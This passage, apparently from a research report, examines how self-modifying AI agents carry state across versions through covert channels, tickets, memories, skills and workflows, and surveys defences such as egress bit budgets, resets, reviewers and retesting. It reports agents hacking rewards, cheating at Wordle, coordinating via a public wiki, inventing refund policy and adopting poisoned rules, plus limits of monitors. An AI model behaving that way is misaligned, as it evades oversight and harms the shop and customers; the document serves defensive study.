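Once analysts have found a channel, they can remove it, slow it down or record its use. The Orange Book, first published in 1983, based that choice on the channel's speed. *A Guideline on Covert Channels* calls a rate above 100 bits per second high because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and a system that can leak text as fast as it normally displays it is hardly secure. Channels below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings, since removing them could greatly reduce performance. Wherever possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits per second, so that administrators can detect and respond to serious leaks.

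Gligor concedes that no specific policy justifies the lower two figures, and argues that a suitable limit depends on what a spy could steal. At 10,000 bits per second, a spy needs more than three minutes to leak one satellite image and gets less than 0.2% of a collection of 10,000 images in an hour, which Gligor considers tolerable. But a channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks a 64-bit encryption key in under 11 minutes. If the key is valid for eight hours, he suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, so that the key expires before the spy has all of it.

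At the Orange Book's three rates, messages of different sizes would take this long:

| Message | Size in bits | At 100 bits/s | At 1 bit/s | At 0.1 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off the second check | 1 | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 10 seconds |
| A complete refund record | 26 | 0.3 seconds | 26 seconds | 4 minutes |
| An encryption key | 64 | 0.6 seconds | 1 minute | 11 minutes |
| Half a page of instructions | 9,500 | 95 seconds | 2.6 hours | 26 hours |
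| One satellite image | 2,097,152 | 5.8 hours | 24 days | 8 months |

The limits make sense for the satellite image, where the damage grows with the number of bits and a slow channel keeps most of the collection safe. They are poorly suited to self-modification, because the most harmful message to the refund agent may be the shortest, as Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion would suggest. An instruction to skip the second check would also work just as well next month, whereas an encryption key is useless after eight hours.

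If an agent changes once a day, its owners would also do better to count the bits that can reach each new version than to measure bits per second. Even a channel of 0.1 bits per second passes 8,640 bits to the next version over 24 hours. The owners should then ask what those bits can select. They should add up all the channels too, which the Orange Book didn't require, because ten channels that each stay just below the limit for recording carry almost one bit per second between them.

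Logs can show that somebody used a channel, but usually not what the message was, because the sender can encrypt it first. The sender can also disguise a signal as ordinary activity. Besides checking its logs, the shop can compare how tomorrow's agent treats refunds with how today's agent does.

### Covert channels and side channels

Most security researchers call a channel covert when the sender signals on purpose, and a side channel when an observer learns something from the side effects of a program that wasn't meant to send anything. Hook's example of a side channel is Paul Kocher's 1996 attack on encryption. It exploits a common procedure that performs an extra multiplication for every 1 in the secret key, so the running time reveals something about the key.

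When a score determines which versions of a self-modifying agent are kept, a covert channel can form without any version intending it. Suppose the refund agent happens to write short replies on busy days, and the next day's agent imitates the replies it finds in old tickets. If customers rate short replies highly, the loop may keep the versions that pass the habit on, even though none of them is trying to send a message. An investigator who looks only for deliberate signals will miss this channel. The matrix includes it because it records what one version can alter and another can read, whatever the reason.

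### A budget for outgoing messages

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) applies capacity limits to agents that use language models. Metere classifies channels differently, calling a channel covert if it carries data in the content of messages and a side channel if it carries data in their timing, size or order. His software sits between the agent and the outside world and checks everything the agent sends. He assumes that an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send, perhaps through prompt injection, but hasn't tampered with the checking software.

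The software keeps an account of bits for each destination, of the kind that engineers call a leaky bucket. The account refills at a fixed rate. For each message, a scanner estimates the largest number of hidden bits that the message could contain, and the software deducts that number. When the account is empty, it delays or blocks further suspicious messages. If an account holds at most $K$ bits and refills at $r$ bits an hour, the agent can send at most

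$$K + rT$$

hidden bits to that destination in $T$ hours, as long as the scanner never guesses too low. With $K = 200$ and $r = 10$, this comes to 440 bits on the first day and 87,800 after a year. Five destinations have five accounts, so the agent could send five times as much in total.

The scanner is designed to overestimate how much information a string could carry. It counts six bits for every character of a random-looking string drawn from 64 possible characters, so a harmless 20-character reference code would count as 120 bits, more than half of a full account. To avoid blocking ordinary business, Metere has the scanner start by only reporting what it would have done. The owners turn on blocking for a destination after seeing its normal traffic.

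To test the whole system, which also rewrites messages to destroy hidden data, he built 15 encoders that hide random bits in text, images, sound or timing, and decoders that try to recover them. He measured the mutual information between the hidden bits and the recovered ones. The share of bits that a decoder gets right would be misleading, because a decoder that guesses might get 52% of 400 bits right, and the usual formula, $1 - H(0.52)$, would give a capacity of 0.001 bits for a channel that carries nothing.

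With every text defence switched on, the measured capacity of all the text channels fell to zero. With the default settings, the average reduction was 60.2%, because four kinds of hidden data got through intact, although the software flagged them every time. Rounding the times at which messages went out left about a fifth of the timing channel's capacity. Releasing messages at a constant pace closed the channel but caused delays that users would notice, a drawback much like the one Lipner described.

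A result of zero means that the decoders Metere tried recovered nothing, and each text result comes from only 20 trials. Someone else might build a better encoder. He also accepts that one bit always leaks, because an agent can choose whether to send a message. One bit is useless to someone stealing a customer database, but it is enough to turn off the second check.

To use such a budget against self-modification, the shop would have to apply it to everything that tomorrow's agent reads, including its own notes and tickets. The scanner looks for data hidden in innocent-looking messages, and "customers are happier when refunds skip the second check" hides nothing, so the scanner would probably count little of it against the budget. Counting every character instead would soon use up the budget and leave the agent unable to answer customers.

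The shop could limit what the later agent reads, for example by showing it only the order number, amount and payment status from each old ticket. This applies Lampson's masking to the agent's input. But if a customer wrote back to say "you promised me a refund yesterday", the agent couldn't look up what it had promised.

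## The environment as a second memory

The shop can't close the ticket system, because the agent has to answer customers and later read what it told them. An open channel is harmless if unused, so the shop also needs to know whether an agent would come to rely on such traces. Experiments with simple learning agents show that marks in the surroundings can partly substitute for internal memory, even when nobody has trained the agents to store anything.

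### State without internal memory

Suppose an agent keeps nothing from one step to the next and chooses each action $a_t$ by looking only at its current observation $o_t$. The action changes the state of the environment, $e_t$, and the next observation depends on the result. Leaving out chance, this gives

$$a_t = \pi(o_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = T(e_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} = g(e_{t+1})$$

Although the agent has no memory, its actions change the environment, which affects what it sees and does next. If a change lasts a month, it can still affect the agent's behaviour a month later. These changes belong to $w_t$, the part of the state update that a narrow form doesn't affect.

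Language models work much like this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as functions without memory. Their weights stay the same between calls, so anything a model needs to know about an earlier call has to be in the new prompt. The harness usually puts it there by adding each action and its result to the end of the text that the model reads. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which examines why small models repeat a tool call they have just watched fail, writes the loop as

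$$C_{t+1} = C_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

where $C_t$ is the text and $\oplus$ means adding to the end. Deleting this text makes the model forget the conversation, but doesn't remove what the agent wrote elsewhere.

### Artifacts

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, give a formal account of how an environment can serve as memory. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees an earlier one. Observation $o$ is an artifact of a different observation $o'$ if an agent that sees $o$ must have seen $o'$ before. In terms of probability, there is an earlier time $t'$ for which

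$$P(O_{t'} = o' \mid O_t = o) = 1$$

In one example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading and unfolds it when she starts again. She can find a folded page only if she has already seen an unfolded one. Similarly, if only the refund agent can approve refunds, and it has to open the ticket first, then it must have seen every ticket marked "refund approved" before the decision was made.

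Their main result, the Artifact Reduction Theorem, concerns a history $H$ of $m$ observations and the actions between them. If $H$ contains an artifact and the observation it refers to, there is a shorter history $H'$ with $m-1$ observations such that

$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H')$$

The shorter history therefore predicts the next observation just as well. To prove this, Martin and colleagues delete the observation that the artifact refers to, which happened $k$ steps ago. The chain rule for mutual information gives

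$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H') + I(O_{t+1}; O_{t-k} \mid H')$$

The last term is the information that the deleted observation adds to the rest of the history. It is zero because the rest includes the artifact, which determines the deleted observation. If Alice's fifth observation is a folded page, and this means that her second was an unfolded one, she can forget the second without losing information. A history with several artifacts can lose one observation for each, as long as the artifacts refer to different observations.

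The theorem is fairly modest. Its proof needs the artifact to establish when the earlier observation happened. A ticket with time stamps would do that, but a folded page doesn't if Alice sometimes leaves the book for a week. The proof also requires certainty, and Martin and colleagues leave for later work the artifacts that give only partial information. A shorter history also doesn't guarantee that an agent will perform better, which has to be tested by experiment.

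### A test for externalised memory

Martin and colleagues measure an agent's internal memory by the number of weights that learning can adjust. They compare an environment that contains artifacts with a copy without them. The copy has the same observations, actions and rewards, but enough randomness that no observation guarantees that a particular one came before it. Suppose an agent with $C$ weights scores $P$ in the original. It externalises memory if every agent of the same design with $C$ weights or fewer scores less than $P$ in the copy. If an agent needs $C'$ weights to score $P$ in the copy, the environment has replaced at most $C' - C$ weights.

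The experiments use a practical version of this test. A small agent that can see an artifact has to do better than a larger agent that can't, by a margin that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the artifact made no difference.

### Paths on a grid

In the experiments, an agent starts in one cell of a 13 × 13 grid and has to find a goal it can't see. It can move in four directions. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and sends the agent back to the start. Every other move earns nothing, so the agent's total reward is the number of times it reached the goal. Each cell has its own faint pattern of pixels, and the agent's view covers the nine cells around it. In some versions, a path or other shape is also visible.

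Most of the agents used linear Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move as a weighted sum of the pixels in view and usually picks the highest. They had between 16 and 576 weights for each of the four moves. An agent with 16 weights used only the central 4 × 4 pixels, so a smaller agent also had a narrower view. Martin and colleagues trained each kind of agent 30 times from different random weights, with these average totals:

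| What the agent could see | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path eight steps too long | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Path that veers away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
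| Landmarks, such as circles and squares | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

An agent with 16 weights that could see the shortest path reached the goal more than three times as often as one with 64 weights and no path, and did about as well as one with 400 weights and no path. Without a path, a linear agent needs 169 weights to give each of the 169 cells its own value, but it can use a much simpler rule when it sees a path, because a few pixels show which way the path runs.

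Other paths helped less, and some not at all. The random path left the agent with 16 weights slightly worse off than no path. Martin and colleagues also trained eight small neural networks, with two or three layers and 4 to 32 units in each hidden layer. All eight did better with the shortest path than without one. The path that veers away failed the memory test for every network, since none that saw it did significantly better than a larger network without it. (Networks of the same size did still score higher with that path than with none.)

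These results are weaker evidence about memory than they appear. The designers drew the fixed paths, so an agent that uses one is reading directions rather than remembering where it has been. Landmarks don't record anyone's past, but they also passed the test in three cases, one with linear agents and two with neural networks. Martin and colleagues conclude that reading may matter more than writing when an agent learns to navigate. That is plausible, but self-modification depends on what the agent itself writes.

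### The agent's own trail

The last row of the table comes closer to self-modification, because the agent's own movement made the path. At each step, the environment marked as many as eight pixels between the cell the agent left and the one it entered. It also erased pixels at random, so a mark had about an even chance of lasting 100 steps. The agents reached the goal 4% to 36% more often than agents of the same size without a trail.

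The memory test gave a clear result at only one size, where agents with 256 weights and a path beat agents with 400 weights and no path. Part of the reason is that, without a path, agents with 400 weights did worse than agents with 256. The test left out the neural networks, which learn from a large store of old experiences and couldn't learn to perform well while the path kept changing. So there is real but limited evidence that an agent can benefit from its own traces.

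Nobody trained these agents to store anything. They earned a reward only for reaching the goal and had no separate action for writing. They left a trail wherever they went and came to use it through ordinary learning, an effect Martin and colleagues call unintentional memory. The designers built the environment to keep this trail, but a ticket system keeps one too, because it automatically saves every reply.

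### The refund agent without its notes

Suppose the shop wipes the refund agent's notes every night and overwrites its record. The agent seems to follow Lampson's rule that a confined program keeps nothing between calls. But on Monday it tells a customer, "We approve refunds under $60 without further review." The shop has no such policy, and the agent wrote this only because it saved a round of questions. When the customer replies on Tuesday, the agent reads its own sentence in the ticket and may mistake it for the shop's policy and repeat it to others. By Friday, a search for similar cases returns dozens of tickets containing the sentence, which now looks like established practice.

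The same can happen with any web page the agent can edit. If it adds a line to the shop's help page, it may look up that page the next day and find the line, with nothing to show who wrote it.

If the agent writes 400 replies a day of 500 characters each, they can hold up to 1.3 million bits, by the same count that gave 1,314 bits for a note of 200 characters. That is enough for about 50,000 refund records. Replies in sensible English carry much less, but still far more than the form. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) point out in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* that support tickets, emails and web pages routinely return a model's own output to it as input, though they don't claim that today's models exploit this without prompting.

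Wiping the notes between trials of different records isn't enough either. The agent might make promises in tickets under one record, and a later record might then earn good ratings because the agent keeps those promises.

### Feedback in language-model agents

Language models, which are much larger than the agents on the grid, can behave badly in response to their own output. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes 2024 work by Pan and colleagues on agents that process their own earlier output. Such an agent may pursue a measurable goal in ways that have harmful side effects. For example, it may make social media posts more and more toxic because this attracts attention. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking because it happens through the text the model reads and leaves its weights unchanged.

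Newer models still hack rewards in context. *COBALT* (2026) gave models faulty test cases as feedback on their programs and found considerable reward hacking even in the latest models it tested. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a hidden way to get the solution. Three models found it, often after several games, and once a model had cheated, it was almost certain to cheat again. Two others never cheated in this set-up. The delay suggests that models cheated repeatedly because the discovery carried over from one game to the next, not just because they had a steady inclination to cheat.

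Mistakes can carry over as well. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors after seeing their own earlier errors, and that asking them to check their work doesn't fully fix this. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect doesn't depend on size among Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, but it disappears when the models reason before they answer.

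All of these effects work through text that the harness keeps for the model. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) removes that text. Its coding agents build a program in three to eight stages, and they start each stage in a fresh container (an isolated software environment) with the folder of their own code but without the earlier conversation. In one task, the first stage is to build a tool that searches Python files, and the second is to add support for JavaScript and C++. An agent that wrote its first version for Python alone now has to work around that decision, although it has no memory of making it.

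In 77% of runs across 36 such problems and 15 models, complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complex. Instructions to write good code improved the first version but didn't slow the decline. Some of the decline may come from adding features, since code written by people also got worse over time, though less often and by smaller amounts. This is good evidence that an agent's work can shape its behaviour after its conversation is gone, though a design habit persisted here rather than a goal.

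An agent can also pick up traces that another agent left. Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy, a term Grassé introduced in 1959 to explain how termites build nests together. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested it with arithmetic. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and multiply the sum by a number it didn't have. A second agent could work out that number, 39, from the digits of 659838, but needed the 34. Each could save intermediate results in a small store, but neither was told in its instructions that other agents existed or that the store was shared. Each saved its own number, found the other's in the store, and answered 1,326.

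In two separately built versions of the experiment, both agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs (first version) and 47 of 50 (second version) with a shared store, and in none of 50 with private stores. Whether agents read each other's entries varied with the model and the prompt. GPT-5.4 agents did so in all 50 runs of the original experiment, and Gemini 3.1 Pro agents in none. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed a sentence telling agents to check the workspace again before submitting, the number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's entries fell from 50 to 1.

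The agents had a store and were told what it was for, so this experiment doesn't show that they would invent one. It also doesn't show that any agent wrote its result for another to find. Outside controlled tests, OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public German wiki as a message board (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*).

None of the controlled experiments shows a large model hiding a goal in its surroundings so that a later version will pursue it. The grid agents had four moves and at most about 20,000 weights, and their trail appeared automatically, so it isn't evidence of a plan. But in the refund agent's case, the sentence about refunds under $60 can do damage even without a plan.

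### Resets, read-only views and fresh environments

The shop can remove some of these routes by restoring the environment between versions of the agent. Orlanski and colleagues note that replacing an agent's code with a reference solution after each stage would break the link between its early decisions and later problems. Doing so would also discard the agent's work and require somebody to write the reference solution.

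Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planarian* that rewinding an agent's conversation doesn't undo a change it made to a database. Restoring its sandbox, the isolated environment where its files and programs run, doesn't restore outside services either. Their system, also called Planarian, restores both the sandbox and the database. It takes snapshots of the sandbox and saves database rows before the agent changes them. To go back, it undoes the database changes in reverse order and then restores the sandbox. In tests on system and database administration, Planarian added only 1% to 3% to the time a task took.

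The larger drawback is that the agent can do less. Planarian blocks any request to an outside service that it can't undo, and its prototype can undo only database operations. The refund agent's main actions are paying customers and writing to them, and the shop can't reliably take back either. Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else changes the part of the service that the agent uses, but customers and staff write in the shop's tickets all day. Restoring Monday's version of the tickets on Tuesday would also delete the messages they had written since.

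Planarian also has a different purpose from containment. After going back, it deliberately gives the agent information about earlier attempts so that the agent can try something else. A shop that wanted a clean start would have to withhold that information as well.

Read-only access restricts the agent less. If the agent can open web pages but not edit or post on them, it can't leave itself a line on the help page. Its visits could still leave a fainter trace if the site lists its most visited pages. The ticket system can't be read-only for an agent that answers tickets, but the shop could mark each reply with its author, so that the agent is less likely to mistake its own words for policy. The entries in the arithmetic experiment had no such mark. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend keeping agents' stores separate and logging their use.

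The shop could also show the agent less of its past. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, models stayed accurate for longer when they saw only their most recent turns. But this suits only tasks in which nothing important happened long ago, which excludes refunds. Some of the past also returns from outside the shop's systems, since a customer who answers an old email usually sends back the agent's earlier message quoted in the reply.

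## Stored memories, skills and workflows that shift later behaviour

The shop set up the refund agent's notes file as a memory, but not its tickets. Many working agents also store skills, tools and workflow rules. Designers often don't count writing to these stores as self-modification, even though the stores exist to change what the agent does later.

### From one rating to a habit

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) followed a customer-service agent much like the refund agent through 100 simulated conversations. In each one, a model playing a customer raised a problem or asked about a policy, and the agent chose an action, such as explaining the policy or paying a refund. An evaluator then gave a rating and a comment, which the program saved to the agent's memory. For each new request, the program retrieved relevant past cases and put them in the agent's prompt,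 along with each action's success rate.

After every ten conversations, Shao and colleagues tested the agent on ten requests. It stayed about as safe as at the start until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had refunded an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings. This explanation is plausible, but the logs show only the order of events. Proving that the entry about that refund caused the decline would take a second run without it.

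The last step, from memory to decision, is clearer in a test that used a hand-written memory. The memory listed a success rate of 99.5% for refunds and 2.0% for explanations of policy. In one entry, a customer had asked about the return policy, received a refund instead, and given a rating of 99 while remarking that they hadn't asked for a refund. When a new customer asked about the exchange policy, the agent refunded that customer's latest order, citing both the success rate and the earlier case.

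The shop could replace this memory with a typed one, in which each entry holds only the kind of request (one of eight), the action (one of four) and the rating (a whole number from 0 to 100). There would be 3,232 possible entries, each carrying at most 11.7 bits, so an entry could not hold a sentence such as "approve every refund". But the agent could still store "policy question, refund, 99" and learn from it that refunds earn high ratings.

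Here the agent would be using an approved channel as intended, and the entry would be valid and true. A narrower format would stop this drift only if it no longer recorded which actions had earned good ratings, which is the memory's purpose. The shop therefore has to judge the content too, but it can't do so from the entry alone, because the entry doesn't show whether the shop owed the customer any money. Ratings can also be missing. Shao and colleagues point out that in the medical version of the test, the worst outcomes may never enter the memory, because the people affected often have no chance to leave feedback.

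### The four paths of misevolution

Shao and colleagues use the word "misevolution" for cases where an agent's own learning changes it in ways that nobody intended and that may do harm. They looked for it in changes to the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

The model path was tested with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. For all four models tested, the share of safe answers on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. An examination of one model's training data found ordinary coding exercises and nothing harmful.

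They also tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising tasks of increasing difficulty. On 140 of the 492 tasks in RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for such agents, its rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after training. The rise was steepest for phishing websites, from 18.2% to 71.4%, while the rate for tasks involving CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep out bots) fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. Training also made SEAgent more capable. Its success rate on ordinary tasks in one code editor, for example, rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. Part of the increase in unsafe completions may therefore mean only that it finishes more tasks. That can't explain all of it, because the agent also began to carry out harmful requests it had previously refused.

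The memory test used SE-Agent, a different system despite the similar name. It practised on 50 software problems over three rounds and wrote strategies based on its experience. With these in its prompt, its refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25%, it neither refused nor fully complied. The share of software problems it solved rose from 46% to 60%. The test compared a short prompt with a much longer one about coding, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from the strategies themselves.

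In a test of tool creation and reuse, agents built on eight models worked through 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first extracts an archive, which may lead it to write a tool, and then extracts another archive that may contain a maliciously named file. On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In about half of these, the stored tool had a flaw. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. In a separate example, an agent built a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records, where ages and postal codes could still identify patients.

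The agents were even worse at judging other people's code. Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in popular software projects, then asked six models to package the samples as tools. The highest refusal rate among the models was 7.3%.

The workflow path involved AFlow, which searches for the best arrangement of model calls. It began with a single call and ended with three separate attempts and a final step that chooses among them. Accuracy on programming problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Nothing in the new workflow looked dangerous. The final step tended to prefer detailed answers, and working malware is more detailed than a harmless imitation. A simple calculation gives a similar result: if the three attempts were independent and the last step always preferred an answer to a refusal, the refusal rate would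 be $0.363^3$, or 4.8%. (Attempts at the same request aren't really independent, so this is only a rough check.)

Shao and colleagues then tried a simple remedy on each path. In every row of this table, a higher figure is safer:

| Path | What they measured | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Absolute-Zero, 7 billion weights) | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75%, after training on 1,000 safe examples |
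| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9%, after a reminder that memories are only for reference |
| Tools (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals to package malicious projects | Not measured | 7.3% | 69.0%, after an instruction to check for safety |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1%, after a safety instruction in the final step |

None of the remedies restored the original level of safety in the cases where that level was known. The reminder about memories did little harm to SE-Agent's performance, since the agent still solved 60% of its software problems with it. In the tests with hand-written memories, a similar reminder reduced the average rate of unsafe decisions from 71.8% to 51.4%.

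### Newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the memory and tool tests on newer models. Some of these researchers had also worked on the first study, and the team kept its design, so this isn't an independent check. Ten of the 11 models acted unsafely in at least nine of ten customer-service cases when given a misleading memory, and in at most one without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the exception, made no unsafe choice in any of the 40 cases across sales, service, medicine and finance.

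With a reminder, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe decisions fell from 100% to zero in sales but stayed at 100% in service. Two other models' rates in sales rose by 20 percentage points with the reminder, but each field had only ten cases, so that is a difference of two decisions for each model.

In the tool tests, models reused a stored tool unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases. Liu and colleagues compare this with a rate of zero before self-evolution, but an agent with no stored tools can't reuse one. The comparison doesn't show how often the same models would have written equally unsafe code from scratch. With malicious projects, the rate of unsafe use was 82% to 95%. A safety reminder reduced this rate from 95.0% to 2.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 88.4% to 83.0% for ByteDance's Doubao.

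Stored experience can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite their own character files. They then tried 30 prompt injections on each of four models, first with the original file and then with one that an agent had rewritten. With the rewritten file, between one and six fewer attacks succeeded on each model. Of the site's 100 most popular posts, 34 discussed safety awareness, so the agents had probably read many warnings. The same freedom to edit might have had the opposite effect on a network where popular posts praised obedience.

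### Poisoned lessons

An outsider who chooses an agent's practice tasks can choose what it learns. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested this on three self-modifying coding agents whose underlying models stay fixed. The agents were Hyperagents; its predecessor, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which writes new tools for itself; and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which in these tests rewrote its own instructions. The attacker controlled only the practice tasks, not the agent or its model.

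There were five such tasks, all about fetching web pages over an encrypted connection. A program should normally check the site's certificate, which helps to show that the site is genuine, but only programs that skipped this check could pass the poisoned tasks. Roesner and Kohno then gave the agents ten new tasks, three times each, with no reason to skip the check. In every run that had used the poisoned tasks, SICA and Hyperagents skipped it in all 30 programs, compared with none after practice on a clean version of the tasks.

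The attack was less reliable on DGM. Its standard instructions ask for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials DGM never wrote the kind of tool the attack needs. Roesner and Kohno had to change those instructions, which a real attacker couldn't do. Even then, only one of three models wrote unsafe programs in the final test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the attack in DGM but not in SICA or Hyperagents, so a model that resists the attack in one harness may not resist it in another.

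One rule that Sonnet 4.5 stored in SICA called for a way to turn off the check "when needed", but the agent turned it off in every test. A person reading the rule might have approved it, since skipping the check can be reasonable on an internal test server.

Roesner and Kohno also had one affected version of each agent continue practising on other tasks. The table gives the number of programs, out of 30, that left out the check:

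| Agent | After poisoned tasks | After more practice on clean tasks | After practice on a general security benchmark | After practice designed to remove this fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM with changed instructions | 30 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| SICA | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Clean practice left the bad rule in place because nothing in it penalised the rule. Targeted practice worked much better, but it required knowing the fault. Even then, only Hyperagents deleted the rule. SICA kept a milder version, and DGM kept the unsafe tool alongside a new safe one.

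Skill libraries have a similar weakness. *EVOMAL* (2026) describes an attack in which someone plants a skill for a coding agent to read. The agent imitates it when writing its own skills, then stores and runs the malicious result. Across six models, the effect persisted after the planted skills were gone. Deleting a planted skill is therefore not enough to stop the attack if the agent has already written others based on it.

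### Defences for stored experience

One obvious defence is to review each lesson before the agent stores it. SICA already has three model reviewers for proposed changes, but they let the bad rule through. In the runs with one model, all three endorsed skipping the check everywhere because it raised the score. Roesner and Kohno added a fourth reviewer and told it to veto security problems. It approved the first change, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, and half of the resulting test programs were unsafe. It rejected the next change, and all the programs after that were safe. Such a reviewer can help, but it should not see the score, and the program should enforce its veto.

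Outside review during training has had better results. In *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a separate model comments on a self-training agent's tasks, reasoning, answers and results, and a summary goes into the agent's prompts for the next round. One model with 8 billion weights resisted misleading memories in 61.0% of cases before self-training and 34.1% after it. It resisted in 43.9% of cases when trained with a fixed safety prompt and 73.2% when trained with the outside reviewer. The benefit varied across the six models tested, and the smallest resisted no better with the reviewer than after ordinary self-training.

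Provenance labels record where an entry came from, as CaMeL's labels do for data, and would help staff find everything the agent had derived from a bad entry. In the ratings case, however, the label would correctly trace the entry to a real conversation, which would not look suspicious. With the planted skills, a label that listed only the author would list the agent, so it would also have to record which skills the agent had read beforehand.

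Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store something from permission to let it influence a decision, which they call activation authority. The shop could let the agent keep its record of high ratings for refunds but not load it when deciding whether to pay a refund. The program that retrieves notes would have to enforce this. *EVOMAL* reports that quarantining new skills contains the attack better than a warning in the prompt but limits what the agent can learn.

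Expiry dates would limit how long a bad entry lasts, but neither Shao and colleagues nor Roesner and Kohno tested them. The results on persistence suggest that a lesson which keeps raising the agent's score will probably return after it expires, and that a copy the agent has rewritten may carry a new date. Expiry would also delete useful knowledge, such as a customer's long-standing complaint.

Another defence is to store examples of refusals. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents became less safe when they stored successful runs of harmful tasks, and that storing refusals made them safer but less useful. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) measured part of this loss of usefulness by putting past refusals in the prompt before ordinary tasks. After 20 refusals, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights wrongly refused 14.8% of those tasks,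 compared with none before. For one of the Qwen3 models, the rate was 0.8%.

Retesting after each update, as SafeEvolve does, measures behaviour directly. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends testing on tasks kept out of the practice set. For safety, those tasks have to include the situations that trigger the fault. Roesner and Kohno's general security benchmark had a task about certificates that didn't mention encrypted connections, and the agent often passed it without using the unsafe rule. The same agent wrote unsafe programs when a task mentioned encrypted connections.

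The shop has an advantage because it knows which decisions could cost it money. It could hold back each day's notes overnight and test the agent with them on policy questions and requests for undeserved refunds. If the agent granted many more refunds, staff could discard the notes before it used them with customers. The tests would have to keep changing, or the agent might learn to pass them without becoming more careful elsewhere.

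### How much of the drift is ordinary error

Some evidence suggests that models make many of these mistakes without any stored experience. In Liu and colleagues' sales cases, 10 of the 11 models acted unsafely 40% to 80% of the time with no memory. Shao and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks with broken tools, and Qwen3-Coder made up a result in 19 of them (63.3%) without memory and 22 (73.3%) with it. Self-training doesn't always reduce safety. Among the six models in Shi and colleagues' main comparison, the success rate of harmful requests rose in three and fell in three.

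Shah and Kathrotia describe how ordinary mistakes get into an agent's stored instructions without an attacker or bad intentions. A single failed run may combine a random accident, such as a one-off timeout, with a real fault in the harness. An agent that writes a new rule after every failure can't tell the two apart, and over time its instructions fill up with rules that contradict each other.

But error can't explain the results that had proper controls, such as the difference between clean and poisoned practice in SICA and Hyperagents, or the difference between the same customer-service models with and without a misleading memory.

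Storage can also turn one ordinary error into many. Suppose that, without memory, the refund agent wrongly pays a refund in response to one policy question in a hundred. If it stores one of those refunds as a success and retrieves it for every later policy question, it could repeat the error each time. A better model would make the first mistake less often, but the shop would still need to control what the agent stores and retrieves to keep a mistake from spreading.

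## Reaching weights, code and graders through ordinary tools

Designers give an agent a memory so that it will act differently later, and a file editor so that it can fix bugs. But the agent's prompt and control code are files too. If the editor can open them, the agent can rewrite itself with a tool that people don't usually think of as a means of self-modification.

### Self-modification without a special tool

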